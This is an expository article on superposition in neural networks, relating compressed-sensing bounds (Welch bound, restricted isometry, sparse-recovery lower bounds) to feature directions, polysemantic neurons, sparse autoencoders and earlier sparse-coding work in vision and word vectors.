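# Compressed sensing, superposition and the geometry of features in neural networks

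## Features, sparsity and interference: what the question is

Superposition means that a layer of an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. At each layer, a network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector, h. The length of h, written m, is the number of dimensions (or width) of the layer. In many layers, each entry of h is the output of one neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand how trained networks work internally, which would be easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, but they seem to be rare in large language models, and superposition is a leading explanation for why.

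By 2006, mathematicians working on compressed sensing had proved that one can compress a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, into a much shorter list and still recover the original. In 2022, researchers found that small trained networks do something similar. How much of what researchers have since found in networks did the mathematics already imply, and how much did they find first and explain afterwards? We need some definitions to make this question precise.

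### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the subject's current vocabulary, but did not firmly adopt any of them. The mathematics requires only that each feature have a value on each input, which is zero when the property is absent, and that the layer assign the feature a direction.

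Suppose there are n features. Write xᵢ for the value of feature i and wᵢ for its direction, a vector with m entries. The activation vector is then a weighted sum,

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx,

where W is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the activations of trained networks have this form, at least approximately. Word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, gave early support: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty were directions that one could add and remove.

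The word "linear" describes only the step from feature values to activations. The feature values themselves can be very nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. The hypothesis also doesn't have to hold for every feature in a network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a claim of superposition requires linearity only for the features it concerns.

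Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that features add together to form h, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value can be recovered from h as a fixed weighted sum of its entries. These claims are not equivalent, though earlier writers often treated them as if they were.

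Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions that are all orthogonal to one another. If n is no larger than m, every feature can have a direction orthogonal to the rest, and projecting h onto a feature's unit-length direction then gives that feature's value exactly. If n is larger than m, at least two of the directions must have a nonzero inner product.

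### Interference and the ways of reading a feature

To read feature i, take the inner product of h with some readout direction vᵢ. The result splits into two parts:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first part is the signal, and the second is interference, which is what other active features contribute to this feature's reading. If two unit-length directions are 80 degrees apart, their inner product is about 0.17, so the second feature at full strength adds 0.17 to a reading along the first direction even when the first feature is absent. If the angle is above 90 degrees, the interference is negative and the reading is too low.

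A feature's readout direction can differ from the feature's own direction, which makes it possible to remove interference between up to m features. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", stored at an oblique angle in a plane. A readout for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction ignores "happy", and a readout for "happy" can ignore "cat" in the same way. The limit of m follows from the rank of the n-by-n matrix of products vᵢ·wⱼ. Exact readout requires this matrix to be the identity, which has rank n, but vectors with m entries give a matrix of rank at most m. With more features than dimensions, therefore, no set of linear readouts can be exact for every combination of feature values.

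Sparsity makes interference tolerable. A set of features is sparse if only a few of them are nonzero on any one input. We can express this as a hard limit of at most k active features, or as a probability p that a given feature is active, in which case np of the n features are active on average. Many features of language must be very sparse. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only active features contribute to interference, so when few are active, the sum has few terms.

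How much damage the remaining interference does depends on the readout, or decoder, and three kinds recur in the literature:

- A linear readout is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of h, plus a constant.
- A linear readout followed by a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, removes negative interference. With a negative constant it removes small positive interference too, though the same constant shrinks the true values.
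- Sparse optimisation searches, separately for each input, for the sparsest x that satisfies Wx = h. In practice it usually minimises the sum of the absolute values of x, a method known as basis pursuit.

A network layer can compute the ReLU readout in one step, whereas basis pursuit requires a separate algorithm. The classical recovery theorems are about basis pursuit and similar searches, which can handle many more active features at a given width than linear readouts can. A theorem about one kind of readout can therefore have little relevance to a network that uses another.

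Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean having more features than dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of some other feature in the set and that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder meets the tolerance for it, and in non-linear superposition if only some other decoder does. Without the recovery condition, any thousand directions in a plane would count as superposition, even if the features could not be recovered.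 Two features with non-orthogonal directions in a wide layer can meet both conditions, so showing that features outnumber dimensions still requires counting them.

### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers who examined networks neuron by neuron repeatedly found such neurons, and the superposition hypothesis arose partly to explain them. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused.

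Suppose two neurons represent two features, with values x₁ and x₂, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron then responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron outputs 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the second outputs 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so both neurons respond to both features. The inner product of the two directions is still zero, and a linear readout still recovers both values exactly. Rotation can change polysemanticity, which depends on how the feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes, but not superposition, which depends on how they lie relative to one another.

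Polysemantic neurons can also arise in models with at least as many dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such models, in which random starting weights sometimes tied several features to the same neuron and training that favoured sparse activity kept them there. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for superposition, because nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from this sort of accident, how much from rotation and how much from a shortage of dimensions.

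### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition fits on a few lines, and Shi and colleagues work it out in closed form. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has a single dimension. Store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal, because the two directions are exact opposites. For the readout, take ReLU(h) as the value of the first feature and ReLU(−h) as the value of the second. There are four possible inputs:

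| Active features | Probability | h | Readout (x₁, x₂) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is the same as when neither is active. The expected total error is 2p². The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and read the second as zero. The error is then 1 whenever the second feature is active, so the expected error is p. Sharing has a lower expected error when p is below 1/2, since 2p² is then less than p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

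That comparison slightly favors sharing because it sets the dropped feature to zero. Setting it to its average, p, would reduce the resulting error to p(1 − p). If the ReLU readout stays the same, the break-even point then falls to p = 1/3. The change hardly matters for rare features.

The best linear readout, used in place of the ReLU, estimates the first feature as p + h/2. Any straight line that rises as h goes from 0 to 1 must fall by the same amount as h goes from 0 to −1, so the estimate of the first feature drops whenever the second is active. The squared correlation between h and each of x₁ and x₂ is 1/2 for every p, so half of each feature's variance stays unexplained however rare the features become. With the ReLU readout, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and tends to 1 as p shrinks. The two unexplained halves add up to p(1 − p), the same mean squared error as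 dropping one feature and guessing its average, so sharing a dimension gains nothing with a linear readout. Elhage and colleagues cite a general result that the linear version of their toy network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

This affects how to interpret linear probes, which are linear readouts fitted to labelled examples. A probe that scores 1/2 on one of these features would suggest that the network's representation of it is imprecise or incomplete, even though a ReLU would read the same feature almost perfectly.

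### When the directions are unknown

Compressed sensing studies the case in the example, where the matrix W is known, often because an engineer chose it, and the task is to recover a sparse x from h = Wx. In sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, W is unknown. We have many vectors h and assume that each is a weighted sum of a few directions from a shared list, the dictionary, but we must find the dictionary and the weights together. Finding the features of a trained network is this harder problem, because we aren't given a list of the features or their directions.

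The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a large one. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Uh + b), where z has many more entries than h, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. The columns dᵢ of D are the learned dictionary, and researchers call the entries of z latents, to keep them apart from the features they may or may not match. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise

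‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

a form that *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out along with its later variants. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises the total activity of the latents, and the number λ fixes the exchange rate between the two. The length ‖dᵢ‖ has to appear, or else the columns must have a fixed length, for a reason given in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026): otherwise training could shrink every latent, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Even with that loophole closed, the penalty pulls the active latents below their proper values and so costs some accuracy, as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes. Newer designs avoid this by, for instance, keeping a fixed number of the largest latents.

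An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the features accurately. Its encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it can make the same mistakes as the readout in the one-dimensional example. Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions +1 and −1, which compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It reconstructs h perfectly on all four inputs, even though both latents are zero when both features are active.

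### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that networks use superposition may mean any of three things, and support for one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest claim is that features outnumber dimensions. The recovery theorems proved well before 2022 that this is possible with a suitable matrix, but they don't show whether training ever produces one. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in a neural network, and their own demonstration used synthetic data whose features they had defined themselves. In a language model, the true features are unknown, and the number of latents in an SAE can't establish how many there are because the researcher chooses it, so the claim needs another kind of evidence.

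Another claim is that interference obeys certain bounds. The rank argument above gives one, which applies to every linear readout. Sharper bounds limit how small the overlaps can be, or how narrow a layer can be for a given k. The classical results predate the experiments on neural networks, but Garg and colleagues describe them as suggestive, and proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for purely linear readout only in 2026, after several years of experiments. These bounds don't settle whether trained networks come near them, or whether measurable quantities, such as a model's loss, change with width as the bounds suggest.

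The most specific claim is that feature directions settle into particular geometric arrangements. The small networks of 2022 produced antipodal pairs, the simplest arrangement, as well as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was "a good chance" that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Prieto and colleagues observe that researchers studying language models have instead reported circles, such as the months of the year in order, and clusters of related features.

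The test for each of these claims is whether someone derived it before anyone observed it, because the experiment could then have contradicted the derivation. A derivation made after the observation started from a known answer, so it deserves credit only if it predicts something else.

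## How many sparse values fit in a few dimensions

If a layer has m dimensions and represents n features, each as a direction of length 1, some of the directions must overlap when n is larger than m. Mathematicians have worked out how much they must overlap, the minimum number of dimensions needed to recover the feature values, and how many more dimensions a linear readout needs.

### The least possible overlap

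The Gram matrix G = WᵀW is the n-by-n table of inner products between all pairs of directions. Each direction has length 1, so each diagonal entry is 1 and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is n. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Because the directions lie in a space of m dimensions, G has rank at most m, so at most m of its eigenvalues are nonzero.

The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. If m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m, with equality only when every number is n/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

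the sum over all i ≠ j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

The arrangements that reach this minimum are tight frames, which spread their directions evenly over the space. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are an example. The bound for n = 3 and m = 2 is 1.5. Each of the six ordered pairs has an inner product of −1/2, so the squares add up to 1.5.

The sum has n(n − 1) terms, and the largest cannot be smaller than the average. The coherence, which is the largest overlap in absolute value, is therefore at least

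√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, published in 1974. For a layer with 768 dimensions and 24,576 features (32 per dimension), the total squared overlap is at least 761,856. Because that total is spread over about 604 million ordered pairs, the coherence is at least 0.036. An inner product of 0.036 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so in principle all the directions could be nearly perpendicular.

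The Welch bound hardly changes as more features are added, so we can't use it to work out how many fit. For 768 dimensions it never exceeds 1/√768, or about 0.036, however many features there are.

### Nearly orthogonal directions, and why they are not enough

Random directions do surprisingly well. If a coin toss sets each entry of W to +1/√m or −1/√m, every column has length 1, and two columns typically overlap by about 1/√m, close to the Welch bound. The worst pair out of hundreds of millions will be further from perpendicular. To estimate how much further, Garg and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of random signs is far from zero. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most n²exp(−mμ²/2). For the layer with 768 dimensions and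 24,576 features, this is below 1% at μ = 0.26, about seven times the Welch bound.

The same estimate also gives the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit for a chosen μ, which grows exponentially, like exp(mμ²/4). With μ = 0.3 and a 1% risk of failure, about 3 million directions fit in 768 dimensions, and about 100 trillion fit in 1,536. This growth needs mμ² to be large. At μ = 0.1 and m = 768, exp(mμ²/4) is only about 7, so it would be better to use 768 exactly orthogonal directions.

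An activation vector is a sum of several directions, so small overlaps between them can add up. Suppose a hundred features have orthogonal directions, and another feature points along their sum, rescaled to length 1. Its overlap with each of the hundred is only 0.1, but the hundred features together, each at strength 0.1, produce the same activation vector as the extra feature alone at strength 1. No readout of any kind can distinguish these two inputs, because a readout depends only on the activation vector.

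Shi and colleagues make the same point with the three directions 120 degrees apart. These have the lowest coherence possible for three directions in a plane, but they add up to zero, so the layer's activations are the same when all three features are equally active as when none is.

Low coherence limits interference when few features are active. Suppose at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and we read each feature along its own direction. The interference is then at most kμ. To tell a feature at full strength from an absent one, the error has to stay below 1/2, so the guarantee requires kμ < 1/2. In the 768-dimensional layer, this argument covers at most 14 active features even if some arrangement reached the Welch bound, and only one for random directions with μ = 0.26. Since μ can't fall much below 1/√m when n is much larger than m, the argument requires a width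 of roughly 4k². Other methods of proof allow more active features at the same width.

### Searching for the sparsest explanation

Compressed sensing reads h by sparse optimisation instead. Finding the sparsest x by testing every possible set of active features is hopeless, because for k = 20 and n = 1,000,000 there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets. The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Basis pursuit therefore solves an easier problem:

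minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to Wx = h.

Standard linear programming software solves this efficiently. To see why basis pursuit tends to find sparse answers, take three directions in a plane: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only the third feature is active, at strength 1, then h = (0.6, 0.8). The correct answer, x = (0, 0, 1), reproduces h, but so does x = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The absolute values add up to 1 in the first answer and 1.4 in the second, so basis pursuit returns the correct one. Minimising the sum of squares would give (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which spreads the activity over all three features.

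Two active features are too many to recover reliably from these two dimensions. If the first two features are each active at strength 1, then h = (1, 1), but basis pursuit returns (0.25, 0, 1.25) instead of (1, 1, 0) because its absolute values add up to 1.5 rather than 2. Searching for the sparsest x wouldn't identify the correct answer either, since both have two nonzero entries.

How many are too many in general? Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, answered with a condition on W that mathematicians now call the restricted isometry property. For each k, let δₖ be the smallest number such that

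(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k nonzero entries. If δₖ is small, W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, and any k of the directions behave almost as if they were orthogonal. Coherence compares directions two at a time, whereas this condition covers every combination of k. The hundred-and-one features above fail it. Setting the hundred entries to 0.1 and the last to −1 gives a vector x with squared length 2, but Wx is zero.

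When δ₂ₖ is below 1, the condition implies that at most one vector with k or fewer nonzero entries can produce a given h. Suppose two different vectors of this kind produced the same h. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and W would send it to zero. This can't happen, because the condition ensures that W sends no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero.

Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stronger condition. Candes and Tao proved that it exactly recovers every x with at most k nonzero entries if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below 1/4. Candes simplified the condition in 2008. As Vompa (2026) notes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a δ₂ₖ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough, and recovery then also tolerates small errors in h.

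A random W satisfies the condition at a modest width. If its entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, then for any one set of 2k columns, the chance that W badly distorts some combination of them falls exponentially as m grows. The number of such sets is large, but its logarithm is only of order k log(n/k). Once m is a large enough constant times k log(n/k), the exponential decay outweighs the number of sets, and the condition very likely holds for all of them at once.

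Earlier guarantees allowed far fewer active features. Candes and Tao mention results for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, which allowed at most about 0.914√m active features, or 25 in 768 dimensions. When the required width scales as k log(n/k), the allowed number of active features grows almost in proportion to the width instead of its square root.

Candes, Romberg and Tao submitted *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, on reconstructing a signal from a small part of its frequencies, in June 2004. Their *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* deals with noisy measurements. *Decoding by Linear Programming* deals with messages that arrive with a few corrupted entries, where the unknown sparse vector is the corruption. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing*, published in 2006, gave the field its name. None of this work involved neural networks.

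The theorems are much better at describing how the required width grows than at predicting the width itself. When m is half of n, Candes and Tao proved that a random matrix allows recovery if at most 0.023% of the n entries are nonzero. In their numerical experiments, basis pursuit worked with up to about 17% nonzero, more than 700 times as many. Donoho and Tanner later found much sharper thresholds by studying the faces of polytopes.

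### Why fewer dimensions will not do

In principle, 2k dimensions are enough to distinguish all vectors x with at most k nonzero entries. We can choose n directions in 2k dimensions so that any 2k of them are linearly independent, and then no two such vectors share an activation vector h. This works only if x is exactly sparse and h is free of error. In a neural network, a few strongly active features could well come with many weakly active ones, so a useful readout would have to tolerate small disturbances.

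*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that stable recovery needs m of order at least k log(n/k), whatever the matrix and recovery method. This matches the upper bound from random matrices. Recovery is stable in this sense if, for any x, sparse or not, the sum of the absolute errors in the recovered vector is at most a constant C times the sum of the absolute values of x outside its k largest entries.

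Their proof for a fixed matrix counts how many shapes fit in a space:

1. Choose a large collection of vectors, each with k ones and zeros elsewhere, such that any two differ in at least k places. Coding theory supplies a collection whose size has a logarithm of order k log(n/k).
2. Surround each vector with a small ball of disturbed versions. In each ball, the disturbance's absolute values add up to at most γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C).
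3. Suppose W sent points from two of these balls to the same h. The recovery method would return a single answer, which would have to lie close to the centres of both balls. The centres would then be less than k apart, which contradicts how we chose them. The images of the balls in m dimensions are therefore disjoint.
4. All the images fit inside the image of one larger ball, of radius (1 + γ)k. Enlarging a shape in m dimensions by a factor s multiplies its volume by sᵐ, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵐ = (4 + 2C)ᵐ images can fit.

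The size of the collection can't exceed (4 + 2C)ᵐ. Taking logarithms gives a lower bound on m of order k log(n/k) when C is a constant.

A separate proof covers random matrices, even if the method only has to succeed with probability 3/4 on each x. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the limit applies even to recovery algorithms with unlimited computing power, because it is a limit on the information that h contains.

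Do Ba and colleagues make two comparisons that show where the logarithm comes from. The first is with non-linear storage, where a computer records the k largest values and their positions. This takes a number of entries proportional to k, so the logarithmic factor comes from storing x as a weighted sum of fixed directions instead. The second is between random and worst-case disturbances. For the vectors in the proof above, order k dimensions are enough if the disturbance is picked uniformly at random from the small ball, because it spreads thinly over all n entries and does little harm. The lower bound, however, requires the method to withstand the worst disturbance of the same total size.

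### One linear readout for every input

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for each h, whereas a linear readout applies the same vectors v₁, …, vₙ to every h. How much less accurate the linear readout is depends heavily on how we measure the error.

Shi and colleagues show that when the features have equal variance and no correlations, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least n − m times the variance of one feature. This again follows from the rank limit on VᵀW, since a matrix of rank m can match the identity in at most m of its n dimensions. The average R² over the features is therefore at most m/n, which is the 1/2 found earlier for two features in one dimension, and 1/32, or about 3%, for 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. Making the features rarer doesn't raise this limit.

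When the directions form a tight frame, the readout that reaches this limit takes the dot product with each feature's direction and multiplies the result by m/n. With 32 features per dimension, a feature at strength 1 contributes only about 0.03 to its own reading. Without the scaling, interference from other features raises the average squared error to 31 times the variance of a feature, far worse than always guessing the average.

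Linear readout looks useless in these figures because they measure squared error, which heavily penalizes small interference when features are rare. If 20 of a million features are active at a time, each is active on about one input in 50,000. A feature that switches between 0 and 1 at that rate has a variance of about 0.00002, so even slight interference on the other 49,999 inputs produces a mean squared error larger than the variance. To decide whether the feature is present, we need only keep the error on each input below a tolerance such as 1/2.

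Garg and colleagues use this second measure. They require directions W and readouts V for which every feature's reading is within ε of its true value whenever x has at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. The same W and V must work for every set of active features and every combination of signs.

Their upper bound on the required width comes from coherence. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the interference from k active features is at most ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the estimate for random directions shows that a width of order k² log(n)/ε² is enough. This width grows with the square of the number of active features, but for fixed k and ε, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, so even a purely linear readout permits a great deal of superposition.

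Proving that a readout really needs close to k² dimensions is harder, because the Welch bound no longer applies. It limits the overlaps between feature directions, but interference depends on the products vᵢ·wⱼ, and V may differ from W. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which the readings are accurate even though the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another, as are the readout directions, and each feature's readout direction is almost perpendicular to that feature's own direction. They start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add a long common vector to every feature direction and a different common vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout direction. The common vectors barely affect the products vᵢ·wⱼ. This cannot happen if the feature and readout directions must all have lengths near 1, but in general, a high correlation between two feature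 directions does not prove that they interfere.

The lower bound therefore starts from the matrix M = VᵀW, which has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, so that each readout responds to its own feature. Alon (2003) proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If M has N rows and its off-diagonal entries are all smaller than η, its rank is at least of order log(N)/(η² log(1/η)). In a narrow layer, then, some off-diagonal entry must be large.

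A single large entry gives only one interfering pair, which isn't enough to cause an error of ε. Garg and colleagues get many pairs by applying Alon's theorem to every subset of about n/(4k + 1) features. With a million features and k = 20, each subset has about 12,300 features. If the layer is too narrow, every such subset contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's reading by more than ε/k.

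Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how many lines a graph must contain if every large group of points has a line within it, implies that this graph has at least 2kn lines. On average, at least 2k features therefore interfere with each reading. Some reading must have at least 2k of them, and at least k of those push it in the same direction. Switch on those k features at full strength, and their combined interference exceeds k · ε/k = ε. This contradicts the required accuracy, so the layer can't be that narrow. The resulting lower bound on m is of order

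(k²/log k) · log(n/k).

It differs from the upper bound only by logarithmic factors. The proof requires ε to be larger than √5 · k^1.5/√n, which comes to 0.2 for k = 20 and n = 1,000,000. In practice this condition excludes only large k or very strict tolerances.

When features take only the values 0 and 1, adding a ReLU and a constant to the readout doesn't change how fast the required number of dimensions grows. A function that never decreases can't reverse the order of two readings. If the output after the ReLU is higher whenever the feature is present than whenever it is absent, the linear reading was already higher, and a threshold on that reading would have separated the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholds, provided k is below √n. A ReLU can greatly improve the accuracy of the values, as it did for two features in one dimension, but the number of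 dimensions needed to tell present from absent on every sparse input still grows nearly quadratically with k.

### A fixed set of active features

In the lower bound's worst case, the interference from all k features has the same sign. On a typical input, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so most of the interference cancels. If each of k overlaps is about 1/√m in size with a random sign, their sum is about √(k/m), compared with k/√m in the worst case. Keeping the typical sum small therefore requires a width m proportional to k, rather than the k² needed for the worst case.

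Vompa turns this into a theorem. Fix the set of active features in advance, draw all n directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and read each feature along its own direction. The feature values may have any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. If there is no noise, the probability that every reading is within ε of its true value is at least 1 − q when

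m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/q).

For a fixed ε and failure probability q, the width is of order k log n. Vompa notes that researchers in hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as long random vectors, had obtained this growth rate in 2021, though their version didn't separate the directions from the feature values. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination of up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, the results agreed with an estimate based on the same kind of probability tail. All the tests used random directions, so they check the calculation but provide no evidence about trained networks.

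Vompa's theorem needs only k log n dimensions, while Garg and colleagues prove that nearly k² are necessary, because their result requires every reading to be correct for every set of active features. Vompa's theorem allows a small chance of failure for each set. If that chance is 1%, then for a typical draw of the directions, about 99% of all sets cause no errors. But a million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20, so some reading is wrong on about 4 × 10⁹⁹ of them.

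Vompa's formula can also produce the quadratic growth in the number of dimensions. To make failure unlikely across all sets and sign patterns at once, the failure probability q has to be smaller than one divided by the number of cases. The logarithm of the number of cases is of order k log(n/k), so ln(2n/q) grows to that order too. The formula multiplies this by k, which gives k² log(n/k). With k = 20, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 1/2, a 1% failure rate on a fixed set takes about 3,100 dimensions, and a guarantee for all sets takes about 42,000.

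The weaker guarantee seems better suited to a neural network, because only some combinations of features occur in a language model and an occasional misreading may do little harm. However, Vompa's theorem assumes that which features are active does not depend on how the directions are arranged. This may not hold, because training adjusts the directions in response to the features that occur together. Features that often occur together might end up with unusually small overlaps between their directions, or unusually large ones.

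The growth rates are easiest to compare with every unspecified constant, including the dependence on ε, set to 1 and with natural logarithms. The last column is for k = 20 and n = 1,000,000:

| Readout | What the bound covers | Width | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Exact recovery for every set of k active features | k log(n/k) | about 216 |
| Linear, random directions | Small error with high probability for one fixed set | k log n | about 276 |
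| Linear, lower bound | Small error for every set | (k²/log k) log(n/k) | about 1,440 |
| Linear, upper bound | Small error for every set | k² log n | about 5,500 |

An engineer would need different widths from these, because restoring the constants and a tolerance of 1/2 raises the linear figures to thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. With the constants set to 1, the lower and upper bounds for a linear readout of every possible input are roughly 7 and 25 times the figure for sparse optimisation at this sparsity. If k rises from 20 to 100, basis pursuit needs about four times as many dimensions, and the upper bound for linear readout grows by a factor of 25.

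### What the theorems leave to training

In the recovery theorems, W is random or designed to serve all n features equally well. In a neural network, gradient descent instead adjusts W in small steps to reduce a loss, and some features reduce the loss much more than others. Dropping a feature may give a lower loss than keeping it and accepting the interference. Shi and colleagues observe that the bounds on overlap limit which arrangements are possible but don't determine which one training will produce. Many quite different tight frames have exactly the same total overlap.

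The lower bounds limit a network only if its features can be recovered to the stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues relied on this assumption when they applied the sparse-recovery bound to their toy networks in 2022. A trained network may work without such accuracy, since its later layers can use a rough estimate of one feature and make no use of another.

It is also uncertain which readout a network can use. A single layer can't run basis pursuit, but Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can run iterative algorithms for sparse recovery. The proof shows that suitable weights exist. Vompa calls it speculative to connect these results to how language models work.

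A network may not read all of its features, even if each one can be read perfectly. Garg and colleagues point out that if the next layer has m₂ neurons, it applies only m₂ linear readouts, so it can't extract exponentially many features one by one. The theorems are also compatible with a network that gives its m most useful features a dimension each and discards the rest.

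## Sparse codes in vision and word vectors before 2022

In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct small patches of photographs of natural scenes from a learned dictionary of patterns, with only a few patterns active at a time. The training minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, as SAE training does. The learned patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the edges that many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. In a 1997 paper, they used an overcomplete dictionary, which has more patterns than an image patch has dimensions.

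Olshausen and Field asked what biological neurons do, so each pattern in their dictionary stood for one neuron that fires rarely. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers who study artificial networks use the method in the opposite direction, starting from dense neuron activity and looking for a sparse code behind it.

### Compressed messages between brain areas

Two connected brain areas often have far fewer nerve fibres between them than either has neurons, so the signals they exchange seem to need compression. In *Deciphering subsampled data* (2010), Isely, Hillar and Sommer proposed that the fibres carry a randomly compressed version of a signal with sparse structure, and that the receiving area learns to recover the sparse code. Engineers using compressed sensing know how the signal was compressed and which patterns make it up. The receiving area has neither kind of information, so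 in their model it runs sparse coding directly on the compressed data.

They tested this on artificial images of 256 pixels. Each image was a sum of 8 patterns from a set of 256, and a random matrix compressed it to 128 numbers. When the patterns were two-dimensional cosine waves, the learned code picked out exactly the right eight for 95.4% of the images, and for all of them once the researchers discarded very small coefficients. The algorithm had found 256 features in 128 dimensions without being given their directions, which is the task that later researchers gave to SAEs. The test was fairly easy, because the formula k log(n/k) for basis pursuit, with n = 256, k = 8 and the constant set to 1, gives only 28 dimensions, far fewer than the 128 used. Natural photographs are only approximately sparse, and the method reconstructed them less accurately.

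The proposal predicts that neurons with long-range fibres should fire less sparsely than neurons that connect only to their neighbours. Isely and colleagues also used it to explain an earlier experiment on newborn animals, in which researchers redirected fibres from the eye to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and cells there came to respond to visual patterns. That result was already known, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. In 2012, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky reviewed compressed sensing as a model of processing in the brain. Elhage and colleagues later suggested that a receiving brain area might not have to decompress its input fully, since their toy networks could do some useful computation on features in superposition.

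### One vector for several meanings

Word vectors gave researchers a trained system in which to look for sparse structure. A standard method assigns one vector to each word, so "tie" has a single vector although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018) that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, and that sparse coding can recover the parts. Their account challenged some researchers' conclusion that a single vector can't represent an ambiguous word properly.

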